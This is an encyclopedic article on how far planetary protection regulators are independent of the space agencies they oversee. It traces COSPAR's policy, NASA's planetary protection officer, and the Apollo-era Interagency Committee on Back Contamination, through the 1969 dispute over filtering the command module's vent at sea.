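# Independence of contamination regulators from the mission agencies they oversee

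## What contamination regulators do and what makes them independent

Planetary protection is the body of rules and practices by which space agencies try to keep spacecraft from carrying harmful organisms or material between worlds. It dates from the late 1950s, when scientists began to worry that the first probes would spoil the Moon and Mars for later study. Governments have assigned the job of judging whether a mission's precautions are good enough to different bodies. In the Apollo years, an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination (ICBC), which included public-health and agriculture agencies, oversaw the quarantine of astronauts and Moon rocks. At NASA today, a planetary protection officer (PPO) does much of the judging. The PPO works for NASA, which is also the mission agency, the body that plans and flies the missions under review. Spaceflight offers some unusually clear cases of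 the old problem of how much a regulator can depend on the agency it regulates before its approval stops meaning much.

### Contamination and the decisions it calls for

Back contamination is the transfer of organisms or harmful material from another world to Earth. If a capsule of Martian soil cracked open on landing and the soil held a living microbe, the microbe could spread into the surrounding desert, and nobody could recover it. Forward contamination is the transfer of Earth organisms to another world. Bacteria from a technician's skin might reach Mars on a drill, and a later instrument might detect them, leading scientists to mistakenly announce that they had found Martian life.

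Both can occur on a single mission. COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, notes in its planetary protection policy (2026) that Earth contamination in a returned sample could cause a "false positive". Scientists might then have to keep the sample in containment, and later missions might face needlessly stricter rules.

Before a spacecraft is built, a contamination regulator assigns the mission a category based on its destination and what the craft will do there. The category determines the requirements. Under COSPAR's policy, an orbiter bound for Venus needs little beyond documentation. A Mars lander without instruments to look for living organisms may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, at an average of no more than 300 per square metre. For this purpose, a spore is a microbe that survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows in a laboratory dish within three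 days. For a lander that does look for life, the limit is generally 30 spores, either for the whole craft or for the parts that handle the sample.

Someone must then check whether the builders have met the limit. Technicians wipe the hardware, culture what they pick up and count the colonies. *Testing the hypothesis* (Sinibaldi, 2026) reported about 12,205 such assays on the European Space Agency (ESA) Mars rover Rosalind Franklin and its carrier, supported by some nine planetary protection engineers and five laboratory technicians. A regulator can rely on the project's own counts or make its own. NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021) provided for both. The PPO followed trends in the project's data and ran separate assays, and the project manager had to give the officer access to the spacecraft, facilities and documents.

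The last decision, whether to release returned material, is the least mechanical. Under the same NASA rules, everyone had to presume that samples from a place such as Mars were hazardous until a safety assessment had been completed and reviewed. COSPAR would let no unsterilised portion out of containment before a programme of tests for life and biological hazard, but it concedes that a universal hazard test might not be credible for an organism nobody has studied. Regulators have no spore count to rely on here, so the decision depends heavily on the judgment of whoever signs. If containment seems to have failed during the return journey and sterilisation is impossible, COSPAR advises abandoning the sample and keeping the spacecraft away from the Earth and the Moon. A regulator who followed that advice would be asking an agency to give up the whole product of a mission it had already paid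 for.

### What the treaty requires and what COSPAR adds

The legal basis for contamination rules is one sentence in Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. It requires states that have joined the treaty to study and explore outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter. Where necessary, they must adopt "appropriate measures" for this purpose. The treaty sentence does not set a numerical limit or set up an inspector, so each state decides what counts as harmful and which measures are appropriate. Under Article VI, a state is also responsible for what its private companies do in space, and must authorise and supervise them. In the United States, NASA says it sees to compliance for its own missions and helps the Federal Aviation Administration evaluate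 missions that NASA does not run.

COSPAR, a scientific body founded in 1958, supplies the numbers that the treaty lacks. Its Panel on Planetary Protection drafts the policy and proposes changes, which the COSPAR Bureau must approve. COSPAR says the panel is split roughly equally between nominees of the responsible national or international authorities and independent scientists; the current list has twelve nominees and nine independent scientists. The nominees serve for as long as their agencies wish, while the scientists serve four-year terms, renewable once. The chair and vice-chairs may not represent an authority responsible for treaty compliance.

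COSPAR has no power over a mission. It is neither a government nor a treaty organisation, and it describes its policy as voluntary and not legally binding. It leaves the national or international authority concerned to certify compliance. The policy becomes binding only when such an authority adopts it. ESA's *Planetary Protection* describes an ESA policy that complies with COSPAR's, and NASA drew on COSPAR's text for rules that bind its own employees.

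An agency can withdraw a directive it has adopted. In January 2026, *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) listed NASA's directive on biological protection for human missions to Mars as cancelled. It also reported that NASA's Mars planners still treated contamination risk as a high priority. COSPAR's policy of the same month says that a human mission does not justify relaxing planetary protection goals, but COSPAR could not make NASA keep the directive.

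### The conflict of interest

A mission agency can measure what precaution costs it. Bearden and Mahr (2017), in *Cost of Planetary Protection Implementation*, found that separately recorded planetary protection costs for six NASA missions averaged 0.8%, presumably of mission cost, and ranged from 0.4% to 1.1%. They said the true total was probably higher because the budgets for individual pieces of hardware included further costs that were not recorded separately. Sinibaldi, ESA's planetary protection officer, estimated up to or around 5% of the total for ESA's Mars landers, more than half of it for facilities and new methods, and perhaps 10–15% for Beagle 2, the first of them. He was arguing that his discipline is not expensive, and ESA's contracts kept him from publishing absolute sums, so outsiders can't easily check the percentages.

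Even if the low figures are right, planetary protection burdens missions in ways besides cost. Bearden and Mahr observed that the stricter categories affect the choice of landing site, the materials, and who may handle the hardware. An extra seal on a sample container adds weight. Sterilisation and testing take time, and because launch windows to Mars open about every 26 months, a delay of a few weeks can postpone a launch by two years. Sinibaldi offers the reassurance that planetary protection costs less than a scientific instrument, but this may not reassure a project scientist who has just lost an instrument for budget reasons.

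The harm that safeguards prevent is improbable, and most of it would fall on people outside the mission. Sinibaldi reports that the European orbiter meant to bring Martian samples home was required to have less than one chance in a million of releasing an unsterilised particle of 50 nanometres or more into Earth's biosphere. A manager who weakened one safeguard would almost certainly see nothing go wrong. If something did, farmers or hospital patients with no part in the mission might bear the loss. Forward contamination would harm later researchers, possibly in another country and not yet born, because COSPAR's period of protection runs for 50 years after launch for Mars and for 1,000 years for icy worlds such as Europa.

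Some invented figures show how an agency's incentives can differ from the public's. Suppose a mission costs $1 billion, and a $10 million precaution would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a release that would do $1 trillion of damage. The precaution avoids an expected $100 million of damage, ten times its price. But if the agency counts only its own possible loss, say the $1 billion mission, the precaution saves it an expected $100,000, a hundredth of the price. Honest, competent and careful managers could reject the precaution on that basis.

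How much an agency's interests conflict with its regulator's depends on the mission. They overlap when the science itself requires cleanliness. An agency searching for life on Mars needs clean instruments to do its research, and Sinibaldi points out that Rosetta, Beagle 2 and Rosalind Franklin all needed clean assembly for scientific reasons. Their interests can conflict over returned samples, because sterilising a sample destroys some of the information scientists hoped to get from it, and a long quarantine keeps it out of their laboratories.

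### Five questions about independence

"Independent" can mean several things, and an agency may claim the word on the strength of just one of them. Five questions make the claim easier to check:

1. Who appoints the regulator, and who pays for its staff and laboratories?
2. Who sets the standard that a mission must meet?
3. Who sees the evidence, and can the regulator gather its own?
4. Who can stop the mission?
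5. Who settles a dispute between the regulator and the mission agency?

COSPAR's panel has a mixed position on the first question, because agencies name about half its members. It does well on the second, because no single agency controls the text of its policy. It is weak on the third, because it sees only what missions choose to share and cannot stop a launch. The PPO's position under the 2021 rules was close to the reverse. The officer could take samples from the spacecraft itself, which no member of the COSPAR panel can demand to do. But the mission directorate, the part of NASA that sponsors the mission, provided the resources for both compliance and oversight. It also issued the mission's category, though with the agreement of the officer or of NASA's safety chief.

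The answers also affect one another. The power to stop a launch is of little use to a regulator who learns of the problem on launch day. Good evidence doesn't help much either if the regulator must take every disagreement to the official who wants the mission to fly.

### The arguments over separation

The standard example of separation comes from nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to license its reactors and oversee their safety. By the early 1970s critics argued that the commission was too lenient on reactors, for instance over emergency cooling, because it wanted them built. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Energy Research and Development Administration, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development, and a new Nuclear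 Regulatory Commission took over licensing when it opened in January 1975. The president appoints its five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and they can refuse a licence without the approval of anyone whose job is to promote reactors. The answer to the first of the five questions is still mixed, because since the early 1990s the commission has recovered most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses.

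Separating the regulator from the mission agency reduces the conflict of interest because an outside regulator's budget and career do not depend on the launch date. Separation also makes disagreements more visible. Two bodies with separate heads have to argue in writing, or before a minister or a legislature, while a single agency can settle the matter in a manager's office and leave little record. The public also has more reason to trust an approval from people who could have refused it without risking their own budgets or careers.

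Opponents of separating regulators from mission agencies usually argue that outsiders know less. The engineers who designed a sample container understand it best, and a health or agriculture department has few such engineers. An outside regulator may therefore miss a real fault or insist on a useless remedy. It may also be too cautious, since it takes the blame for an accident but gets little credit for a successful mission.

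Information also reaches outsiders late. COSPAR recommends that missions share their protection plans before launch, but it gives them up to six months after launch to share the procedures and computations they actually used. By then, nobody can clean the spacecraft. Lateness causes trouble inside agencies too. NASA warned in its 2021 rules that late notice of complex secondary payloads could put a mission's success at risk. Bearden and Mahr advised projects to consult the PPO early and to plan for planetary protection at every step of design and testing. Sinibaldi credits part of the success of JUICE, ESA's mission to Jupiter's moons, to joint decisions by engineers, scientists, safety staff and planetary protection staff. The purely protective work on JUICE cost well below 1% of the total.

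This evidence supports involving the regulator early, but it is weaker support for keeping the regulator on the agency's payroll, since a law or an agreement could give an outsider the same early access that NASA's rules gave the PPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it reassigns them after some years so they do not grow too close to the staff they inspect.

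## How health and agriculture agencies gained power over Apollo

The ICBC grew out of advice that NASA set aside for several years. In February 1960 the Space Science Board, through which the National Academy of Sciences advised NASA, recommended that NASA join other agencies in a committee on interplanetary quarantine and develop a national policy for material returned from other planets. It suggested including the Public Health Service (PHS), the federal health service headed by the Surgeon General. Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, found that NASA, then busy preparing to put its first astronaut into space, took little notice. In 1962 the board's summer study asked NASA to quarantine returning astronauts as well as their samples, with no more success. In April 1963, Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine raised the danger at a budget hearing. NASA officials promised studies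 but told her that early flights did not obviously present a hazard.

Biologists had little standing at NASA at the time. In *Organizational Strategies for Protection Against Back Contamination*, a 1976 study of the Apollo quarantine done for NASA, Michaelsen and Mahoney noted that the agency opened an Office of Life Sciences in March 1960 and dropped it in a reorganisation in November 1961. Most of the people who thought about organisms that missions might bring back therefore worked elsewhere and needed a way to influence NASA.

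### The 1964 conference and the Houston meeting

The board tried again on 29 and 30 July 1964, this time at a conference with representatives of the PHS, the Department of Agriculture, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Army. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, an online history of the lunar landings, participants concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon, and that negative tests would show only that nobody had found life yet. They wanted astronauts, spacecraft and samples to go straight into isolation, the astronauts for at least three weeks, and scientists to examine the samples only behind "absolute biological barriers".

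An anonymous reader at the Manned Spacecraft Center (MSC), the NASA centre in Houston that ran Apollo spacecraft development, wrote "Like witches" in pencil beside the passage about negative results. The complaint was fair, because nobody can prove that a whole world is lifeless. Whichever side had to supply that proof would lose the argument.

Over the next year the other agencies began telling NASA they had legal rights in the matter. In May 1965 NASA's Administrator and the Surgeon General agreed to set up an advisory committee on back contamination. At a meeting in Washington on 31 July, the Public Health Service insisted that NASA clear the samples at an isolated station before bringing them into the country. Only later did it accept a laboratory inside the continental United States. The Manned Spacecraft Center had already begun planning that laboratory, which became the Lunar Receiving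 Laboratory (LRL), and needed to know how strict the quarantine would be.

MSC hoped to keep quarantine simple. Elbert King, who worked on the lunar samples there, drafted a position with the centre's medical experts. Only material from below the surface would count as potentially hazardous, and quarantine would end as soon as the samples proved free of unknown organisms. King presented this position when PHS officials came to Houston on 27 September 1965. He argued that the lunar surface was much like what someone would design to be sterile, because it had no water and lay in a hard vacuum, exposed to intense ultraviolet light, particles from the Sun and severe swings of temperature. He concluded that astronauts who touched only the surface should not need rigorous isolation.

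James Goddard, who ran the PHS's Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, asked whether anyone present could be certain that no microorganism survived anywhere on the Moon, perhaps in a sheltered spot. When nobody could, he insisted on strict quarantine and said the issue would justify the expense even if it came to $50 million. A month later, MSC estimated that the laboratory building would cost $9.1 million, excluding its special equipment.

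NASA was then flying the Gemini missions in Earth orbit, and their crews came home without quarantine. The MSC staff asked whether PHS immigration officers would let Apollo astronauts into the United States if NASA handled them the same way. The PHS officials said no.

Goddard had not shown that the Moon was dangerous, and King may have had the stronger scientific argument. But Goddard put the burden of proof on NASA, and his agency could act if NASA did not meet it.

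### Why the threat carried weight

The Public Health Service (PHS) had legal authority to make and enforce regulations against the introduction and spread of communicable disease. Apollo capsules landed in international waters in the Pacific, so every crew had to re-enter the country, and the PHS could refuse them permission to land even if the mission had otherwise succeeded.

Two other departments also claimed authority. The Department of Agriculture controlled imports of soil, organisms, and the insects and other carriers that spread disease. *Restricted by Whom?* (Pugel 2017), a review of the Apollo arrangements by a NASA author, adds plant pests, stone and quarry products to the list. Moon rocks fit that wording fairly well, although its drafters surely had ordinary cargo in mind. The Department of the Interior cited its authority to protect fish and wildlife, which applied from splashdown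 because anything that leaked from a capsule would enter the ocean. However, the department had no obvious means of keeping a crew out of the country.

NASA had the weakest legal position of the four. Congress had not mentioned extraterrestrial contamination in the 1958 act that created the agency, and had given it no power to quarantine anyone.

The health officials' legal position also had gaps. Under the Public Health Service Act of 1944, the government could detain people only to stop diseases that the president had listed by executive order, and he could not list an undiscovered one. Michaelsen and Mahoney thought it debatable whether the federal government could lawfully quarantine a space mission at all. They thought any such power belonged to the PHS and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior, not to NASA.

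NASA might have won a legal argument with the agencies, but it had strong reasons to avoid one. President Kennedy had promised a landing by the end of the decade. MSC planned to have a working laboratory by 1 January 1969, which left little more than a year for construction after allowing time for design, testing and corrections. The Space Science Board had also already treated the risk as real, and a quarrel with the nation's health officers over "Moon germs" would have been very bad publicity for a programme that depended on annual appropriations.

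MSC gave way quickly. In October, Owen Maynard, head of its Systems Engineering Division, told his branches to assume that NASA was "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the earth" and not to give the standard answer that weight, cost and schedule allowed no changes. If the problems proved insurmountable, as he conceded they might, he wanted the hazards documented.

Within months the PHS had become useful to NASA as well. In March 1966 a House subcommittee struck the laboratory from NASA's budget. Some members doubted the need for it, and others did not see why it had to be in Houston. According to Apollo Explorer, NASA supplied statements from the PHS, and George Mueller, the head of manned space flight, returned on 31 March to explain the quarantine requirement at length. He told the subcommittee that the chance of bringing back anything deadly was "one in a hundred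 million", but that biologists considered the risk real. The subcommittee restored the money, and Congress approved $8.1 million of the $9.1 million requested. MSC had wanted a sample laboratory since early 1964, before it planned for quarantine. The health officials' demands made the building larger and more expensive, but they also helped NASA persuade Congress to fund it.

### Who sat on the committee

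On 15 November 1965 Hugh Dryden, NASA's Deputy Administrator, wrote to the Surgeon General to propose a joint advisory committee and a liaison office. The resulting committee was broader than he had suggested, as it also included the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences. The National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* dates its founding to January 1966, while Carter gives 1 March. Carter reports that NASA dropped the word "advisory" from the name because the regulatory agencies refused to be limited to giving advice.

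The charter gave the ICBC conflicting duties. It had to protect public health, agriculture and other living resources, as well as the scientific integrity of the samples, without compromising Apollo's operations. David Sencer, who had taken over the Communicable Disease Center, became chairman. Apollo Explorer lists the original members, and the committee's 1967 release plan gives a later roster. The comparison below groups the members on each list by employer.

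| Employer | Members in 1966 | Members in the 1967 plan |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 5 | 6 |
| Public Health Service | 3 | 2 |
| Department of Agriculture | 1 | 1 |
| Department of the Interior | 1 | 1 |
| National Academy of Sciences | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

The six outsiders on the 1966 list could have outvoted NASA only if they all agreed, including Wolf Vishniac, the University of Rochester biologist who represented the Academy. On the 1967 list, NASA had a majority. Michaelsen and Mahoney found that the founding documents set no voting procedure, so the change matters less than it might seem. But they also found that the agreement reserved the post of executive secretary for a NASA member and that the committee could not meet unless someone from NASA attended.

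A head count also does not show the divisions within NASA. Two of NASA's members in 1967 were Charles Berry, who headed the medical directorate at MSC, and Wilmot Hess, who headed its science directorate. They were fighting for control of the LRL, and Carter reports that the PHS backed Berry while the geologists backed Hess. NASA's members would not necessarily have voted together on quarantine, but they all worked for an agency whose main task was to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home.

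Michaelsen and Mahoney thought a committee was the wrong way to settle this disagreement. They argued that a panel of experts works well when its members share a goal and are unsure only how to reach it, because they can pool what they know, but that members with different goals have to bargain. The regulatory agencies wanted to keep organisms out, while NASA wanted approval to fly, and Michaelsen and Mahoney concluded that NASA used the ICBC to avoid bargaining over the difference. Their conclusion may be a little harsh, since NASA did make expensive changes to satisfy the committee, but it fits what happened when the two sides tried to write down the committee's powers.

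### The 1967 agreement

The negotiations took more than eighteen months. NASA wanted the ICBC to inspect the LRL periodically, review plans and offer advice. The regulatory agencies wanted final approval over every part of the programme that might affect containment. The two sides signed an interagency agreement on 24 August 1967 that gave each some of what it wanted, but not equally.

The regulatory agencies promised not to take any action that might affect the lunar programme, such as refusing to admit a crew, without the "unanimous recommendation of the agencies represented on the Committee". Carter points out that NASA was one of those agencies. The PHS could now carry out the threat it had made in Houston only if NASA consented.

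NASA made a weaker promise in return. Robinson (1970), in *Contamination of Earth's Ecosystem by Extraterrestrial Matter*, a doctoral thesis in law, quotes the clause. NASA's Administrator had to consult the head of each of the other agencies before taking any of four steps:

- changing the procedures for isolating astronauts and samples
- changing the containment tests at the LRL
- changing the tests on astronauts and lunar material
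- releasing either the astronauts or the material from quarantine

He could skip the consultation if the regulatory and Academy members had unanimously recommended the step. Carter describes another exception for actions necessary to the safe conduct of the mission, and thinks NASA could have stretched it to cover almost anything it did to protect the crew or the spacecraft.

If Agriculture alone objected to releasing a box of rocks, the outside members would no longer be unanimous, so NASA's Administrator would have to consult the Secretary of Agriculture. The Administrator could then release the rocks anyway, because the clause required only consultation. If Agriculture instead wanted to impound the box and every other outside member agreed, NASA could still prevent it by withholding its own recommendation, provided that impounding the box would affect the lunar programme.

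People who have studied the committee disagree about whether it had authority or only gave advice. Robinson wrote that the agreement gave it authority to evaluate and approve the procedures against back contamination. Michaelsen and Mahoney found its functions limited to "advising", "recommending", "considering" and "reviewing". The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) also described the committee as a source of advice. The committee did approve procedures, and NASA treated its approval as necessary. But nothing in the clauses that Robinson and Carter quote obliged NASA to stop if the committee did not approve.

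The agencies still had their statutory powers, because an interagency agreement cannot repeal an act of Congress. A Surgeon General who feared an epidemic might have broken the agreement and closed the border. NASA could not rule this out, which probably gave the outside members more influence than the agreement did.

### Who could end the quarantine

The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination's *Quarantine Schemes for Manned Lunar Missions*, drawn up in mid-1967, set out who would approve the release of astronauts and samples, which the agreement had left unsettled. If the astronauts stayed healthy for about 21 days, they could leave after the committee reviewed the data. If the samples contained no living organisms and harmed none of the test animals and plants, the committee would recommend that NASA release them. In both cases the plan also required formal clearance by the regulatory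 agencies "when necessary", but it did not specify who would decide when it was.

If technicians found an organism they could not identify as terrestrial, testing would continue, and scientists outside the LRL might receive only sterilised samples or have to work behind biological barriers. If an astronaut developed an unexplained illness, NASA's own medical team would recommend what to do and the ICBC would review the recommendation. If a landing went wrong, the plan relied on a quarantine control officer, a post that MSC had created. He was to obtain direction from the ICBC's regulatory members, but only to the extent possible during a disaster.

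NASA had already worried that approval would take too long, because in principle each regulatory agency had to agree before the scientists could have their samples, and the decision then had to pass through NASA headquarters to Houston. In January 1967 Robert Gilruth, the director of MSC, sent his deputy, George Low, to Atlanta to discuss this with Sencer. Apollo Explorer reports that the two men readily agreed on a shorter process. One official at MSC would hold the committee's authority to approve the test protocol and release the samples. The ICBC would write the procedures, its representative in Houston would certify that the laboratory had followed them, and Gilruth would then order the end of the quarantine. NASA headquarters had already indicated that it could delegate its own authority to him.

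The arrangement would give scientists their material sooner, so they could measure short-lived radioactive isotopes created on the lunar surface before they decayed. It would also help the outside agencies. By settling the conditions for release months in advance, they could prevent anyone from improvising looser ones while the astronauts were asking to go home.

In exchange, each agency gave up its separate chance to refuse at the end. The final order would come from the head of the centre that had trained the crew and built the laboratory, and whose scientists were impatient for the rocks. Much also depended on the committee's representative, G. Briggs Phillips, the PHS official stationed at MSC, who could report what he saw but had no authority over the people doing the work. Certifying that the staff had followed the procedures was most useful if the procedures anticipated the problem,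 which was hard to ensure for an organism nobody had seen.

Under the arrangement Gilruth signed the release order, but in practice the ICBC still judged whether the samples were safe. After Apollo 11, Apollo Explorer reports, the committee reviewed the biological tests, concluded that the lunar material was harmless and notified Gilruth that he could release the samples at noon on 12 September 1969.

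NASA also gave a role in the release process to the Office of Manned Space Flight, the headquarters office in charge of flying Apollo. A directive of April 1969 made the office responsible for certifying to the Administrator that the regulatory agencies' recommendations and legal requirements had been met before any release.

### NASA's own quarantine rule

By 1969 the agencies with quarantine laws had agreed not to use them against Apollo without NASA's consent. NASA was about to run a quarantine but had no quarantine law of its own, so it tried to fix this by issuing a regulation. The regulation, part 1211 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 1211), appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 launched.

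The rule covered any person, animal or object that had been "extraterrestrially exposed", meaning that it had touched another celestial body or entered that body's atmosphere, or had been close to something that had. It could therefore apply to a sailor who handled an unsealed capsule as well as to an astronaut. Violations carried a criminal penalty.

Robinson argued that NASA lacked sufficient legal authority for these measures. The NASA lawyer who had played a major part in drafting the rule helped him. He also complained that NASA had made no official effort to consult the public, at home or abroad, about the standards it was adopting. Federal agencies normally have to give 30 days' notice before a rule takes effect, but this one appeared only eight days before Apollo 11 came home. Robinson examined whether citizens could seek an injunction against a mission, and he drafted a bill to give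 NASA and other agencies clear quarantine powers. Michaelsen and Mahoney reported in 1976 that the legal position was still unclear.

NASA may have relied more on consent than on the rule. Technicians at the LRL signed agreements not to try to break out if ordered into quarantine, and that their next of kin would not claim their bodies if they died there. Astronauts had careers to protect and were unlikely to sue. The rule would have mattered most for someone who had not consented, such as a fisherman who reached a stray capsule before the Navy did.

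Sources disagree about whether the rule lapsed in 1971, 1977 or 1991, and each date has some basis. NASA stopped applying the rule in 1971, when lunar quarantine ended after Apollo 14. The best date for when the rule lost its legal force is 1977, when NASA revoked it, but the government did not formally remove it from the Code of Federal Regulations until 1991.

### The president's approval

National Security Action Memorandum 235, which the Kennedy administration issued in 1963, required the president's approval for large scientific or technological experiments that might have major or lasting effects on the environment. This put another decision-maker above NASA and the regulatory agencies. The administration sent the memorandum to most of the departments that might conduct such experiments or have concerns about them. According to Pugel, the head of the sponsoring agency notified the president's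 Special Assistant for Science and Technology and asked for approval. The assistant reviewed the agency's material, could seek advice from the National Academy of Sciences and international scientific bodies, and made a recommendation to the president.

Pugel says NASA used the memorandum both for Apollo's back contamination arrangements and for launches carrying nuclear power sources. She stresses that a merely possible effect was enough to trigger a review. The quarantine question could therefore reach the president, who could cancel a launch. But NASA's Administrator had to open the process, and he supplied the material on which the review began. The president also had a stake in the decision, since Kennedy had set the deadline for the landing and his successors kept to it.

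### The five questions applied to the ICBC

NASA did not employ the ICBC's outside members, so it could not end their careers for being difficult. But the committee had no funds of its own, so any investigation it wanted had to come out of NASA's budget. Michaelsen and Mahoney add that the outside members had other full-time jobs and could give the committee relatively little time. Stationing Phillips in Houston partly made up for this. In December 1966 he reported that the LRL had "no management structure, no director and very little staff", and listed seventeen matters that needed immediate attention. NASA created a new science directorate the next month, although other groups had also been pressing it.

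The committee had more influence over the standard. It approved the quarantine tests, and the PHS insisted on a major part in developing them. But Baylor College of Medicine wrote the first version under a contract with MSC, and Vishniac, who was from outside NASA, proposed the most important relaxation. He warned that the astronauts might return with very little material, and argued that the tests should look only for infectious organisms rather than for life in general. The committee moved toward his view, and by June 1967 it estimated that an acceptable set of tests would need 1.2 kilograms, about 5% of the material expected. Some MSC managers had feared that the procedures were becoming unworkable, and they welcomed his suggestion. Outside members can lower a standard as well as raise it, but Vishniac at least had no launch date to meet.

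The ICBC saw much of the evidence but produced little of it. It could review results and question MSC's engineers, as it did about the capsule's ventilation filter. But NASA owned the laboratory, and NASA's contractors supplied the technicians. The committee had no laboratory of its own where it could repeat a test if it doubted the result.

The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination (ICBC) had no formal power to stop the mission. Its influence came mainly from the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, because NASA wanted the committee to certify, before the first crew returned, that the building could contain organisms. According to Apollo Explorer, the ICBC granted that certificate on 5 June 1969, less than six weeks before Apollo 11 launched. Carter thinks the Public Health Service could in theory have delayed the whole landing programme by refusing to certify NASA's procedures. By June, that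 would have meant holding up a launch awaited around the world over a danger that most scientists did not believe in.

No independent body could settle disputes. If the outside members disagreed among themselves, NASA's Administrator had to consult the heads of their agencies but could then overrule them. An agency could appeal only to the president, which would have meant asking him to postpone the Moon landing.

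## The dispute over opening the Apollo capsule at sea

The ICBC came closest to asking for a postponement in April 1969, a hundred days before Apollo 11 launched. The dispute was over how to move three possibly infected astronauts from their capsule, the command module, floating in the Pacific, to a quarantine trailer on the recovery ship. They would then travel in the trailer to sealed rooms at the Lunar Receiving Laboratory (LRL) in Houston.

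### Two openings in the capsule

After splashdown, a ventilation system gave the crew outside air for breathing and cooling, according to NASA's *Environmental Control Subsystem*. It also pushed cabin air out through a valve. The crew had to leave through the other opening, the hatch. A lunar microbe floating in the cabin could have escaped by either route.

Planners at the Manned Spacecraft Center (MSC) recognised the gap in 1966. Apollo Explorer reports that in October of that year the ICBC studied the equipment that cleaned the cabin air and was satisfied that it would filter out airborne bacteria on the flight back. If so, only the astronauts were likely to carry anything home. But at about the same time the committee also raised the idea of a filter for the valve, and MSC objected. Afterwards MSC believed that the committee had accepted its recovery plan, but the committee remained uneasy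 about it.

### The options and the objections to them

The committee preferred to have the recovery ship hoist the capsule, with its hatch still shut, onto the deck, where the crew could walk to the trailer through a plastic tunnel. The men would still have needed ventilation while they waited for the ship. Recovery managers feared that the capsule might fall and injure the crew. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* attributes this risk to the capsule's attachment loop, which was too weak and could have pulled loose, dropping the craft and its crew into the sea. After Apollo 11, the ship lifted the capsule only once the astronauts were out. According to NASA, a flexible tunnel joined the capsule to the trailer so that a man inside the quarantine could unload the Moon rocks.

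A filter on the ventilation valve would have cleaned the air leaving the cabin. MSC replied that an effective filter would weaken the ventilation too much, and that attaching it to a floating capsule in a rough sea would endanger the swimmers. The committee later suggested adding a fan, which might have met the first objection but not the second. A filter that swimmers attached would also have missed any air vented before they arrived. IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*, which draws on a historian's later criticism of the quarantine, says the capsule also vented during its descent.

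MSC favoured biological isolation garments, zippered plastic coveralls with respirators. In the final plan, as Time's *Guard Against the Unknown* described it, a frogman wearing one would open the hatch, throw in three more and quickly close it. The astronauts would put them on inside and then climb out. The garments would contain whatever the men carried on their bodies or in their breath, but not the cabin air, which could escape each of the two times the hatch opened. Michael Collins, who flew on Apollo 11, later made fun of this: "You got to open the hatch! All the damn germs come out!" (quoted in Howell, 2019, *Apollo 11 Moon Landing Had a Plan for Lunar Germs*). The garments were also uncomfortable, and according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Apollo 11*, Collins and Neil Armstrong worried in the recovery helicopter that they might overheat.

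None of the three measures would have ensured containment on its own. Even with both a filter and garments, the hatch would have been open to the air for a time, and keeping it shut would have meant lifting the capsule with the astronauts inside.

NASA had good reason to resist keeping the capsule closed at sea. Virgil Grissom nearly drowned in July 1961 when the hatch of his Mercury capsule blew off after splashdown and the capsule sank. He and two other astronauts died in a launch pad fire in January 1967. Everyone involved knew that a recovery could kill people, while there was no evidence of lunar microbes.

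The choice depended heavily on guesses about two probabilities that nobody had measured. George Mueller estimated a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of bringing back anything deadly. If lifting the occupied capsule had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all three men, a figure invented here for illustration, the expected loss would be 0.003 lives. Even if the lift removed all the danger from the Moon, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if a deadly organism would kill more than 300,000 people, as a new epidemic might.

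### Fourteen months of requests

In February 1968, after scientists outside the government expressed concern, the committee's chairman, David Sencer, reopened the subject. The committee asked MSC for a detailed account of containment at every stage from the lunar surface to the LRL, and for its plans if the capsule came down outside the main recovery zone. Apollo Explorer reports that this surprised Apollo officials in Houston, who thought they had settled these questions long before. MSC's engineers went through the subject again at the June meeting, and the committee kept it on the agenda.

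In October the committee repeated that the valve needed a filter. It wanted the work "energetically pursued to avoid what could be compromised and untoward decisions", which presumably meant hurried decisions just before a launch. Robert Gilruth, MSC's director, ordered another review. His staff again concluded that the garments were the best containment available, but offered stricter precautions against carrying lunar dust into the capsule. In March 1969 a small group from the committee tentatively agreed.

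The full committee met in Houston on 28 and 29 March. The dust plan seems to have reassured members somewhat. But MSC had also rehearsed a recovery, including the use of the garments, during the Apollo 9 flight that month, and the results convinced the committee that the procedures would breach containment.

Distrust had also grown between the two sides. Apollo Explorer attributes the revival of the dispute to the committee's belief that MSC was not cooperating because its engineers thought the problem unimportant. The committee had some grounds for this belief. In Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?*, Martin Alexander, a Cornell microbiologist who had discussed the quarantine with people in the Apollo programme, quoted one of them as saying, "Of course, it's a sham, but what else could we do?"

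### What Sencer asked for

On 7 April Sencer wrote to Thomas Paine, who had been confirmed as NASA's Administrator the month before. He expressed dismay that MSC seemed neither to appreciate the problem nor to be making serious efforts to correct it. He argued that if organisms escaped during recovery, the rest of the expensive quarantine would be useless, and the public and other scientists would criticise NASA severely.

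He told Paine that the committee had considered recommending a delay to the first landing so that NASA could correct the fault. It had decided to recommend something weaker:

- NASA should definitely require a filtration system for the command module on all future lunar missions.
- The first mission should have one if possible, but only if it would not delay the launch.
- The remaining risk was acceptable only if the crew kept lunar dust in the capsule to a minimum, and if NASA thoroughly trained the recovery teams in contamination control and made them follow it.

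The committee had therefore given the launch date priority over the filter before NASA replied. The wording also left much of the decision to MSC, which opposed the filter. MSC would estimate whether one could be ready by July, and the committee had no engineering staff to check the estimate.

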